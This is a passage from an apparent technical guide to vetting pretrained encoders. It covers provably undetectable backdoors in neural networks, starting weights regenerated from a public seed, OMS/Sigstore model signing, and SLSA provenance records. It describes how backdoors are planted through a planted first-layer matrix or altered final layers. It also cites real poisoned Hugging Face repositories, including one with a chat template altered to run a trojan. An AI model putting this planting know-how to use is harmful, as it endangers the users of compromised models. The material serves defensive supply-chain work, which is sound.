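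Distinguishing the two distributions is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. The second network uses ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The proof for this network assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph. Both backdoors stay hidden even if the attacker reveals the training data and the random numbers he used.

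Anyone who sees an input both before and after the attacker alters it can recover the key to these backdoors by subtracting one version from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key to the cosine network also gives the attacker little advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs without it.

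### Extending the proofs to practical networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) covers a much wider class of networks, but the trainer must first obfuscate the network by rewriting it so that its workings are unreadable. The kind of obfuscation the proof relies on is far too slow for practical use.

Choudhary and colleagues backdoor ordinary trained image classifiers by changing only the fully connected layers that turn the encoder's embedding into a class. Their attack adds a faint signal along a secret direction and covers it with random noise. On CIFAR10, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time with a small convolutional network, 93.5% with a ResNet-18 and 99.6% with a small vision transformer. Across three datasets, Neural Cleanse and two newer scanners had an average advantage of only 0.12.

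Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the clean one with similar noise added, not with the clean classifier. They argue that this comparison is fair because the noisy copy gives the same answers and contains no backdoor, so a sound scanner should accept it. An inspector who had the original weights would see the change at once. The attack doesn't affect a team that downloads only the encoder and trains its own classifier, because the backdoor is in layers the team never uses.

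*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an attack on modern networks that uses directions the network has already learned instead of adding a foreign signal. The claim that nobody can detect the attack is a conjecture, not a theorem.

### A backdoor hidden from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

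- The first layer multiplies the input, a list of $n$ numbers, by a matrix $A$ of random normal numbers to produce a shorter list of $m$ numbers. Training never changes this layer.
- The remaining layers together are bi-Lipschitz. A small change in what enters them cannot cause a very large change in the output, and a large change cannot cause a very small one.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

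The attacker first picks a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, at random. He then draws each row of $A$ from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that the row's product with $z$ is almost zero. He trains the other layers honestly. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

so the later layers receive almost the same numbers for $x+z$ as for $x$, and the network gives both inputs nearly the same output.

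The matrix does not reveal the backdoor because honest matrices also have lists that work like the attacker's secret one. There are $2^n$ possible lists and only $m$ products to make small, so some lists will work by chance. Let $N(A)$ be the number that work for a matrix $A$. The attacker's procedure produces each matrix with a probability density proportional to the honest density times $N(A)$. Bogdanov and colleagues show that when $m$ is much smaller than $n$, $N(A)$ is usually close to its average, so the two distributions almost coincide. An honest network therefore has the same flaw as a backdoored one, but nobody knows where it is.

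They measure the remaining difference by the total variation distance between the honest density $\rho_0$ and the attacker's density $\rho_1$:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(\rho_0,\rho_1)=\frac12\int\big|\rho_1(A)-\rho_0(A)\big|\,dA$$

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the largest advantage any inspector can achieve by any method is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

Suppose the first layer turns $n=1{,}000{,}000$ pixel values into $m=100$ numbers. Then $\sqrt{m/n}=0.01$, and an inspector with that advantage would judge 50.5% of models correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. The 0.01 shows only the scale, because the bound also contains an unspecified constant and a logarithmic factor. The logarithm alone raises the 0.01 to about 0.03.

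The bound cannot be made much lower, because a simple test comes close to it. The inspector adds up the squares of all the entries of $A$. The attacker has removed nearly all the variation in one direction from each row, which lowers the total by about $m$ on average. In the example, the total for an honest model averages 100 million and typically varies by about 14,000 either way, while the backdoor lowers it by about 100. On a single model, the test is therefore right only about 50.1% of the time.

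### What the secret gives its holder

Bogdanov and colleagues call two different inputs a collision when their outputs are nearly equal. Anyone who holds $z$ can make a collision from any input by adding $z$ to it. An outsider who has all the weights cannot efficiently find even one collision with outputs nearly as close. The ratio of the smallest output distance an outsider can efficiently achieve to the holder's grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$, apart from smaller factors that depend on the network.

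This second guarantee is weaker than the first because it assumes that lattice problems are hard. With unlimited time, an outsider could find a secret of the same kind by trying every possible $z$, but she still could not tell whether anyone had planted it.

This backdoor gives its holder a different power from BadEncoder, whose patch moves any picture's embedding to a class the attacker has chosen. Here the holder can change a picture without changing its embedding, but only by adding the same pattern of static, faint or strong. He cannot use this to make the classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, but he could defeat a system that relies on different pictures having different embeddings, such as one that checks whether an image has been altered. It is an open question whether similar methods could give an attacker more control.

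A trainer could also use the secret $z$ honestly, by revealing it later to show that they produced the model. Anyone could check the claim by running the network on just two inputs.

### The Fashion-MNIST experiment

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small version, a tiny encoder trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale images of clothing, each 28 by 28 pixels. Its fixed first layer turns the 784 pixel values into 256 numbers, and an extra penalty during training keeps the later layers close to bi-Lipschitz. A simple classifier on top of the encoder's embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models.

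To make the change easier to see, they added a scaled-up $z$ to each picture. They first made the pictures greyer so that no pixel would go out of range, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the embeddings of an ankle boot picture and its altered copy were much closer together than those of two ordinary ankle boot pictures.

The experiment shows that the backdoor works in a network that has learned something useful, but not that the backdoor is well hidden at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for future work. With $m=256$ and $n=784$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little. A rough calculation that treats the totals as normally distributed suggests that adding up the squares should already identify about 58% of such models correctly.

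Bogdanov and colleagues also tested how hard it is to find the secret list planted in a single layer with $n=100$ and $m=10$. The planted list gave a product $Az$ of length $1.6\times10^{-10}$, while the best list that three search methods found gave a product of length 0.03. But the researchers had made the planted product much smaller than the theorem allows, so an inspector with unlimited time could tell these matrices from matrices with nothing planted in them. They think it plausible that no efficient test can.

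### How far this is from real encoders

Few real encoders have a frozen random first layer. CLIP and the usual SimCLR encoders learn their first layer along with the rest, so training would alter a planted matrix and might destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor, planted in random starting weights, can survive ordinary training, and nobody has shown that one does in an encoder of practical size.

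Real encoders also tend to break the second constraint, because they often shrink the data again in later layers and ReLU units turn all negative numbers into zero. But the holder's collisions need only the first half of the constraint, that small changes stay small. The other half is needed to prove that outsiders cannot find collisions of their own. A real encoder with a frozen, strongly compressing random first layer could therefore carry a working and well-hidden backdoor even if the full theorem did not apply to it.

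For someone choosing an encoder today, BadEncoder and its successors are a far more practical threat than the backdoors in these theorems. The theorems matter because they show that inspecting the weights, however thoroughly, cannot replace knowing how the supplier produced them.

### Why repeating the training may not help

A customer may be able to weaken a backdoor without detecting it. One method in the 2022 paper adds random noise to each input several times and averages the outputs, but it works only if there is a limit on how much the attacker can change an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method or related ones can remove some backdoors, depending on the task. Choudhary and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened their backdoor in some settings but not reliably.

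The alternative is to check how the supplier made the model. A replay recomputes training steps and compares the results with the supplier's record. Whether it exposes a backdoor that inspection of the finished model can't find depends on where the attacker intervened. The last column below assumes that the customer repeats the whole published run and that the run's data and code contain nothing malicious.

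| Backdoor | What the inspector may see | Undetectability | Does a full replay expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature circuit (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Outputs only | Computational | Yes, because honest training does not produce the circuit |
| Random features (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022) | Everything | Computational | No, if the trainer supplies the random numbers |
| Altered final layers (Choudhary and colleagues) | All weights | Computational, against a noisy copy | Yes, because the attacker changes the weights after training |
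| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Everything | Statistical | No, if the trainer supplies the first layer |

Suppose Roadview, the hypothetical supplier from earlier, publishes its data, its code and a file of starting weights whose first layer contains a planted matrix. The customer loads the file, repeats the training and gets exactly Roadview's encoder. The match claim is true even though the clean-recipe claim is false. Reading the recipe more carefully will not help her, because the only part Roadview tampered with is the matrix, and its numbers look random.

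Statistical tests on the starting weights cannot close this gap. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) warn that such tests are too loose even against a cruder trick, choosing starting weights to support a false account of the training. When a planted matrix has the right shape, the theorem limits every possible test.

### Starting weights that anyone can regenerate

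In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues listed three ways to deal with tampered randomness. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. A public encoder has many customers, who cannot each supply the numbers, so the practical version is a public draw:

1. Before training, the trainer publishes digests of its data and code. It also names a standard random-number generator and a public random value that does not exist yet, such as the result of a national lottery on a stated date.
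2. When the value appears, anyone can hash it together with the digests to get the seed, the short number from which the generator starts.
3. The trainer generates the starting weights from that seed and trains the encoder.
4. A customer regenerates the weights from the same seed and compares them with the ones in the recipe.

This blocks the attack, which requires the attacker to choose $z$ first and then build $A$ around it. If the seed determines $A$, he has to find a good $z$ for a matrix he did not choose, which is the same problem outsiders face. The protection is computational, since it relies on the same lattice assumption.

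A trainer who can choose the seed could try a great many. He could fix $z$ and wait for a matrix that suits it, but with $m=100$, even a weak collision, in which every row's product with $z$ is at most a tenth of its typical size, would occur for about one seed in $10^{110}$. He would do better to search for a $z$ that suits each matrix. But if that search has a negligible chance of success on one matrix, trying $K$ seeds multiplies the chance by at most $K$, so it stays negligible for any number of seeds he could feasibly try. A published seed therefore stops this particular backdoor even when the trainer chose the seed, provided that the generator's output is as good as random.

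Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, found that machine-learning frameworks differ widely in how they generate random numbers and choose seeds. Common generators such as the Mersenne Twister are built for speed, and do not guarantee that an attacker cannot work backwards from the numbers he wants to an internal state that produces them. A cryptographic generator seeded through a hash prevents this. The generator must also be designed by someone other than the trainer, who could build a backdoor into it.

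A trainer who can try a million seeds can expect to find one whose starting weights have a property that arises by chance once in a million. Choi and colleagues compute the seed from the dataset, but a trainer could still get a new seed by changing one pixel. If the seed instead comes from a public value that appears only after the trainer has published its digests, the trainer gets only one seed. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) similarly uses an unpredictable seed so that a model prepared in advance fails the check.

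Even then, a trainer could register a thousand slightly different plans before the lottery, or abandon a run whose seed it disliked and announce a new one. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with the same problem in running language models by requiring that retries be limited in number and that an auditor be able to count them. For training, this would mean a public log of every plan the trainer registered, including abandoned ones.

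The seed should also determine the order of the data and the random cropping and colouring of pictures. Prabhu and colleagues cite attacks that plant backdoors by manipulating either one while leaving the data unchanged. The same seed can, however, give different random numbers on different processors. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), five types of graphics processor produced identical random tables from the same seed only up to 40,960 entries. Generating larger tables in pieces of that size solved the problem.

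The work needed to check an encoder depends on whether training changed its first layer. If the layer was frozen, it is still present in the finished file, so the customer can regenerate it and compare the two in moments, without repeating any training. Otherwise, regenerating the starting weights shows only where the run began, and she still needs evidence that the released encoder came from that run.

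## Verifying the signature on the model files

Before a customer asks how a supplier trained an encoder, she needs to know that the files on her disk are the ones the supplier released. A digital signature can give her evidence of this with almost no effort, provided that she checks it against the right publisher and it covers everything she will load.

The main tool for verifying signatures on model files is model-signing, a free program. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released version 1.0 in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the program's signature format as a standard. OMS works with any type of model file, so encoders need no special version.

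### What the publisher signs

An encoder usually arrives as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file that describes the network's layout, settings for resizing images, and sometimes loading code. The publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could then combine signed files that do not belong together. An attacker could pair this year's weights with last year's configuration, and both signatures would be valid.

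OMS uses one signature for the whole folder. The program computes a digest for every file and writes a manifest, which lists each file's name beside its digest. To save time, it can split a very large file into chunks $C_1,\dots,C_n$, of 1 GB each by default, and compute

$$h=H\big(H(C_1)\,\|\,\cdots\,\|\,H(C_n)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining the digests end to end.

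The program signs the manifest and puts the manifest and signature in an envelope. It adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate, and saves the result as one file, normally called `model.sig`. It doesn't change the model files.

### Long-lived keys and ten-minute certificates

A publisher can sign with an ordinary private key, but it then has to keep that key secret for as long as anyone trusts it. By default, model-signing uses Sigstore instead, a signing service built for open-source software. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how it works:

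1. The publisher's program creates a new pair of keys for this one signature.
2. The publisher logs in to an account with an approved service, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that proves it controls the account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the new public key to the account. The certificate typically lasts 10 minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
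5. Rekor adds an entry and returns a proof that the entry is in the log. The publisher no longer needs the private key.

The signature remains usable after the certificate expires, because the log entry carries a timestamp showing that the signing happened in time.

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but cannot remove them without detection. It arranges its entries in a tree in which each digest covers the two digests below it, so the digest at the top covers every entry. To prove that an entry is present, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digests on the path to the top, and the verifier recomputes the top digest from them. In a log of a billion entries, this takes about 30 digests.

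The log can also help a publisher discover that a thief has signed a file from its account, because the log will contain an entry the publisher did not make. The publisher has to look for that entry, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity. A publisher that signs with its own key creates no log entry, so it gets no such warning.

### A release with one altered weight file

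Suppose Roadview, the hypothetical supplier from earlier, signs its traffic-sign encoder with these commands:

```
pip install model-signing
model_signing sign roadview-encoder --signature model.sig
```

The second command opens a login page, and a Roadview employee signs in as `release@roadview.example`. A customer who has downloaded the folder and `model.sig` then runs the following, with the address of Roadview's login service in place of `LOGIN_SERVICE`:

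```
model_signing verify roadview-encoder \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "release@roadview.example" \
  --identity_provider "LOGIN_SERVICE"
```

The program checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, recomputes the digest of every file, and compares the results with the manifest. If an intruder at the hosting site had replaced the weights with a backdoored version, the comparison would look like this (the digests are invented and shortened):

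| File | Digest in the signed manifest | Digest of the downloaded file |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 41c7e0… | 41c7e0… |
| `preprocessor.json` | b8025d… | b8025d… |
| `load_encoder.py` | 6ea913… | 6ea913… |
| `weights.safetensors` | 9f2c44… | 07d1ba… |

Verification fails because of the last row. The intruder could edit the manifest to list the new digest, but that would invalidate Roadview's signature. He could also sign a new manifest from his own account, but the customer asked for Roadview's signature. In a demonstration with an IBM language model, Red Hat deleted the configuration file after signing, and the program reported a signature mismatch.

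Reading the files takes up nearly all of the verification time. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 14 GB language model in 1.4 seconds and a 2,276 GB one in about 32 minutes. Checking the signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. Most image encoders are much smaller than either model.

Hashing can take longer on slow disks. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that hashing 140 GB after the download added 53% to the delivery time, while hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1%.

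### Which publisher to expect

The `verify` command has no default identity because none would be sensible, so the customer has to supply the signer's account and login service. The result is only as reliable as her source for them. If she copies them from the page that offers the download, an impostor can list his own account there.

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer identified a malicious Hugging Face repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, that impersonated OpenAI's openai/privacy-filter. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), it copied the real repository's description almost word for word and included a script that installed password-stealing software. It reached the top of the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats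 OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer as saying that the figures were almost certainly inflated. The impostor could have signed every file correctly from their own account, so a signature check would have exposed the fake only to users who knew to expect an OpenAI account.

The publisher's own website is a better source for the signer's expected identity than the download page, because an attacker would then have to alter both. IBM, for example, tells users of its signed Granite models which IBM account and login service to expect. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of software packages, lists two other approaches from the SLSA framework. The project can store the expected identity in its source repository, or the customer can accept the first identity she finds and raise an alarm if it later changes. The second approach protects her updates but not her first download.

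A publisher can also have an automated job sign the model files instead of an employee. On GitHub, the signing identity is then the address of the file that defines the job, including its branch. A customer who expects that address will reject a model file that a Roadview employee signed by hand.

### Which files the signature covers

A valid signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign the weights or the packaged program but leave templates and metadata unsigned, so these can still be changed later. The paper's attack uses those unsigned files, and it fails if the defender signs and verifies the whole release.

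For an encoder, the configuration and loading code matter as much as the weights. The harmful part of the fake Privacy Filter was its loading script. Meiklejohn and colleagues also cite work on architectural backdoors, which depend only on the network's layout. An attacker can plant one by editing the file that defines that layout, so an encoder could have a backdoor even if its signed weights are genuine.

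Attackers already use the same trick with ordinary software. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports on downloads that contained a real program signed by OpenAI or Anthropic and a malicious library that the program loaded when it started.

A signature also has to cover each file completely. In November 2026, the Russian news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* described a scan of 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories by a security specialist named Düzgün. He found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign he studied most closely, attackers had appended a Windows program to a language-model file, after the weights. They also changed the model's chat template so that every reply began with a command that would extract and run the program. The model otherwise worked normally.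 A digest of the weights alone would have missed both changes, but OMS hashes whole files.

Neither Hugging Face case involved a trigger hidden in the weights, and Düzgün's scan was not designed to find one. Meiklejohn and colleagues mention a closer parallel, in which researchers uploaded a language model they had designed to give false information on chosen topics.

Model-signing ignores git-related files by default, and a user can tell it to ignore others. The customer should check that she loads nothing from an ignored path. She should also read the loading code, because a signed script can download files that the manifest does not cover.

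### Missing signatures and old versions

An intruder who controls the hosting site can delete `model.sig`, and the signature gives no protection if the customer's system then loads the encoder anyway. Kliukovkin has proposed a check that stops KServe, an open-source system for running models, from starting a model if the signature is missing or the verifier crashes. An intruder can then easily keep the service from starting, but Kliukovkin considers this acceptable. His design also includes a mode that only issues warnings, for use while publishers adopt signing, though he says it provides no security.

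Many publishers have never signed anything, so a customer who insists on a signature will have to reject many encoders. Her best alternative is to get the digest from the publisher through a separate channel, or from someone who downloaded the file long ago. Failing that, she can record the digest of the copy she tested and make sure her systems load only that copy. This protects her from later substitutions, but she still won't know who made the file.

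Kliukovkin points out that a basic check accepts anything the expected publisher has ever signed. Suppose Roadview discovers poisoned pictures in the training data for version 1 and releases a clean version 2. An intruder at the hosting site can keep supplying version 1, whose signature is still valid, or substitute another Roadview model. The customer therefore needs to specify the model's name and version as well as the signer, or else the exact digest.

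The user should verify the signature on the model files when downloading them and, ideally, again just before loading them, because somebody could alter them in between. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends both checks in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025).

### Which attackers a signature stops

The table assumes that the customer knows the right identity and version, verifies every file she loads, and rejects unsigned files.

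| Attacker | Does verification stop him? |
|---|---|
| A stranger who uploads an altered copy | Yes |
| An intruder at the hosting site | Yes |
| A thief with the publisher's upload password | Yes, unless the same login can also sign |
| A thief with the publisher's signing account | No, but the log records his signature |
| An insider who alters the weights after signing | Yes |
| An insider who alters the weights before signing | No |
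| A contributor of poisoned images, or a supplier of tools or starting weights | No |
| A dishonest trainer | No |

Stolen upload credentials are a realistic threat. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, any of which might have let an attacker upload models in someone else's name. They also suggest that a hub could act as the login service for signing, so publishers would need no extra step. More publishers would probably sign, but the protection would be weaker, because a thief with a publisher's hub login could then sign as well as upload. An intruder with deep access to the hub might be able to sign as anyone.

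How well a signature protects against insiders depends on when the publisher signs. The Roadview engineer in the earlier example altered the finished weights before the company signed them, so the signature covered her version. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, with a second signature at publication. If Roadview's training job had signed the weights as soon as it finished, the altered file would not have matched that first signature. Even then, the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure, as Google (2025) acknowledges.

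### Is signing useless against backdoors?

A trainer who plants a backdoor can sign the encoder like any other, and it will pass every check described so far. Meiklejohn and colleagues, who support signing, say that users cannot tell from a signature alone what a model does or how its publisher produced it. A signature can also give false comfort. HiddenLayer notes that the backdoored software in the SolarWinds attack went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid signature.

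Both Meiklejohn et al. and CoSAI still give several reasons to sign. Both have a stake in signing, since Mihai Maruseac, who chairs the model-signing project, co-wrote the Meiklejohn paper and edited CoSAI's.

The simplest reason to sign model files is to prevent substitution. If OpenAI signed CLIP and users checked that the signature came from OpenAI's account, an outsider's backdoored copy would fail the check. Users who verify the signature would also detect any changes made by a distributor. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is too strong, because the protection depends on users verifying the signature.

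CoSAI also argues that signing makes publishers accountable, because customers can stop trusting a publisher whose signed claim turns out to be false. This argument is weaker for backdoors. A trainer who signs a backdoored encoder claims only to have released it, which is true. Losing trust also matters little to someone with a new account, though it matters more to an established company with a reputation to protect. In either case, customers will not lose trust over a backdoor that nobody finds. If somebody does find one, other users can compare digests to see whether they have the same file.

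Signing is most useful against a dishonest trainer when he targets a particular victim. He would prefer to give the backdoored encoder only to that victim and a clean one to everyone else, including anyone likely to scan it. With Sigstore, the victim's copy needs its own signature and entry in the public log. Meiklejohn and colleagues compare this to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. It lets a website's owner discover a false certificate, though it does not stop an authority from issuing one.

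A trainer who wants to avoid a suspicious second log entry has to give everybody the same backdoored file. If any one user then scans the file or repeats the training run, the result applies to all users. The log helps only if somebody looks at it, and an outsider who sees two digests from Roadview cannot tell whether the second belongs to a targeted copy or a routine update. The customer can reduce this risk by comparing her digest with those of other users, or with a list of releases on Roadview's website.

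### How many publishers sign and how many users check

CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. HiddenLayer says that Google's Kaggle is adopting the format too. IBM still describes its model signing as experimental, and the model-signing package still had an "alpha" label in October 2025, six months after version 1.0.

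Hugging Face has long let publishers sign each recorded change to a repository with their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 showing that fewer than 2% of its models used this feature. Those figures predate OMS and may be out of date.

Signing is more common in open-source software, but Sigstore is still rare there. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) examined 5.87 billion recorded changes to source code and found signatures on 17.59% of them. Only 0.02% of those signatures were of the type that includes Sigstore's. Signing a change to source code differs from signing a finished release, so the comparison with models is rough.

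There is less evidence about verification, and none of the adoption figures measures how many users verify signatures. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that users still had to check model signatures by hand when loading a model from storage, and his proposal for KServe was still under review. A separate Sigstore tool can check signatures automatically on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, but operators have to install it and mark the programs it should cover.

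A team that downloads an NVIDIA encoder from NGC can therefore expect a signature to check, but for an encoder from Hugging Face, it will probably have to ask the publisher for a digest.

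## Checking the provenance record and who vouches for it

A customer who has verified the signature on an encoder knows who released it but not how they made it. A provenance record lists the code, data and environment that produced the file. She can check some of that list herself, but for the rest she depends on the record's signer, which could be the trainer, a separate company that ran the training job, or the processor that ran it.

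### What a provenance record contains

Many tools write these records as in-toto statements (in-toto is an open framework for software attestations). Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, a predicate, a `_type` field that gives the format, and a `predicateType` field that names the kind of information in the predicate.

SLSA defines the predicate for provenance. It treats making a file as a build, in which a platform runs a process on inputs. When Google proposed using SLSA for models, it treated a training run as a build and the training data as one of the build's dependencies. Google saw no need for special extensions, though it said SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models.

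A record for the traffic-sign encoder from Roadview, the hypothetical supplier, could look like this. The digests are invented, and short labels replace the web addresses that a real record uses for types and builders.

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "weights.safetensors",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c44…" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
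  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "roadview/train-encoder",
      "externalParameters": {
        "repository": "roadview/encoder-training",
        "ref": "release-1",
        "config": "simclr-signs.yaml"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "encoder-training",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "7be01a…" } },
        { "name": "signs-v3",
          "digest": { "sha256": "c51d90…" } },
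        { "name": "starting-weights",
          "digest": { "sha256": "e8a377…" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "roadview/gpu-cluster" },
      "metadata": {
        "startedOn": "2026-03-02T08:00:00Z",
        "finishedOn": "2026-03-09T17:30:00Z"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

| Part of the record | What the customer can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
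| Digest of the weights | Whether her file has the same digest | Nothing |
| Repository, version and settings file | Whether Roadview uses these for official releases | That the run used them |
| Digest of the code | Whether the published code matches, and what it does | That this code ran |
| Digests of the data and starting weights | Whether the published copies match | That the run used these copies and no other inputs |
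| Builder | Whether the signer may sign for this builder | That the builder is secure and its operators are honest |
| Start and finish times | Whether they are plausible | The times themselves |

If Roadview keeps its dataset private, the customer can't check the dataset's digest. The digest is still useful, because Roadview cannot later pass off a cleaned-up dataset to an auditor as the original.

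The customer can confirm that each published ingredient has the stated digest, but cannot tell from the record alone whether those ingredients produced the weights. The Roadview engineer who altered the finished weights could write this record by hand with the new digest and get Roadview to sign it, and every check in the middle column would still pass.

Even an honest record may be incomplete. Under SLSA, a builder should list everything the build fetched, including files fetched by downloaded scripts, but even the highest build level requires only a best effort. For an encoder, the missing item could be a folder of extra training images.

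The customer's software should also accept only strong hash functions. A statement may list several digests for a file, and in-toto counts the file as a match if any one of them matches. If the software accepted an obsolete function, an attacker could prepare two files with the same digest under that function, have the harmless one recorded and deliver the other.

### Comparing the record with what the customer expects

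SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification has the customer start with a list of builders she trusts and the identities that may sign for each. For Roadview's encoder, she or her software would then:

1. Verify the signature, and confirm that this signer may sign for `roadview/gpu-cluster`.
2. Compare the digest of the downloaded weights with the one under `subject`.
3. Confirm that the statement is a provenance record and not, say, a test report.
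4. Compare the build type, the repository and the other external parameters with the values she expects, and reject any parameter she does not recognise.
5. Follow the dependencies back as far as she thinks worthwhile.

The fourth check is necessary because an accurate record can describe the wrong build. SLSA assumes an attacker who can start builds and publish files but cannot change the official source code. A Roadview employee with that access could copy the training code, add the BadEncoder step and run the copy on the official cluster. The cluster would sign an accurate record of that run, and the warning sign would be the unfamiliar repository name in the record.

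External parameters are those that users of the platform control. SLSA also allows internal parameters, which the platform sets itself. The customer does not have to verify these, because she has already decided to trust the platform, but someone who wants to repeat the run may need them.

The fifth check could go on indefinitely, because the starting weights have their own data and code, the code has a compiler, and, as SLSA points out, the compiler has a compiler too. SLSA also allows for some dependencies having no record at all. For an encoder, checking the starting weights is a much higher priority than checking the compiler. Anyone who has verified a dependency can publish a signed summary of the result, so the next customer doesn't have to repeat the work.

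### Bills of materials

A supplier may offer a bill of materials, which lists components, instead of or alongside a provenance record, which describes a particular run. The two main formats for a bill of materials are CycloneDX, which Ecma International has adopted as a standard, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation project. They overlap enough that JFrog lets users export the same model record as either CycloneDX 1.7 or SPDX 3.0, according to its *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog*.

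The sample in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a fictional text-to-speech model. It names the older model the new one derives from, links to a document on how the older one was made, and refers to the training dataset. It also gives an error rate, known limitations and ethical concerns. But it contains no digests, which is a weakness for anyone worried about tampering. It identifies the dataset by a web address and the version "SNAPSHOT", so the owner could replace the contents without making the entry wrong.

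OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, identifies models more precisely. Its example names a Hugging Face repository and a commit hash, a digest that identifies one state of that repository. The guide shortens the hash to seven characters for references within the document. The customer should compare the full hash, because seven characters allow about 268 million combinations, few enough for an attacker to search.

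The person who compiles a bill of materials may have had no part in training the model. JFrog's product, for instance, collects whatever metadata it can from the model's source and lets users with permission edit some of the fields. If a user of such a tool signs the result, the signature shows who compiled the list, but that person may have only copied the trainer's claims.

### What official guidance asks for

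In June 2025 the G7's cybersecurity agencies set out a concept for AI bills of materials, which Germany published as BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) followed in May 2026 with a list of minimum elements, in seven groups. Several of them would help someone vetting an encoder:

- the digest of the model's files, and the hash function used
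- any earlier model from which the supplier fine-tuned this one
- a digest of each dataset, with its origin, collection method and processing steps
- a digital signature from the author of the document

The list separates the document's author from the model's producer, so a reader can see when a third party wrote the description. An author who does not have the model file may enter its digest as "unknown".

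A supplier could provide every element on the list and still not disclose enough for anyone to repeat the training. The list doesn't include random seeds or the order of the data, and a supplier can describe the training method just by linking to documentation. A customer who wants to regenerate the starting weights from a public seed would have to ask for that separately.

The elements are voluntary, and the working group says a bill of materials is not enough by itself. It recommends connecting the list to tools such as vulnerability scanners. These check for known problems, so they could flag an outdated library but not a backdoor that nobody has reported.

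The G7 list adds to the minimum elements for ordinary software, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners revised in July 2026 in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements* also mentions separate international guidance, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, which warns that pretrained models and third-party datasets bring their own supply-chain risks.

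### The trainer's own record

How much a provenance record proves depends mostly on how hard it would have been to forge. SLSA's *Build* levels rank records on roughly this basis:

- **Level 0** has no requirements.
- **Level 1** requires a record, which may be incomplete and unsigned. SLSA calls it trivial to forge.
- **Level 2** requires a hosted platform to generate and sign the record. Forging one takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one.
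- **Level 3** requires a hardened platform. One run cannot influence another, and the build's own steps cannot reach the signing key.

At level 2, the Roadview engineer might be able to copy the signing key by adding a line to the training script. She could then alter the weights after training and sign a record for the altered file. Level 3 prevents this by denying the script access to the key.

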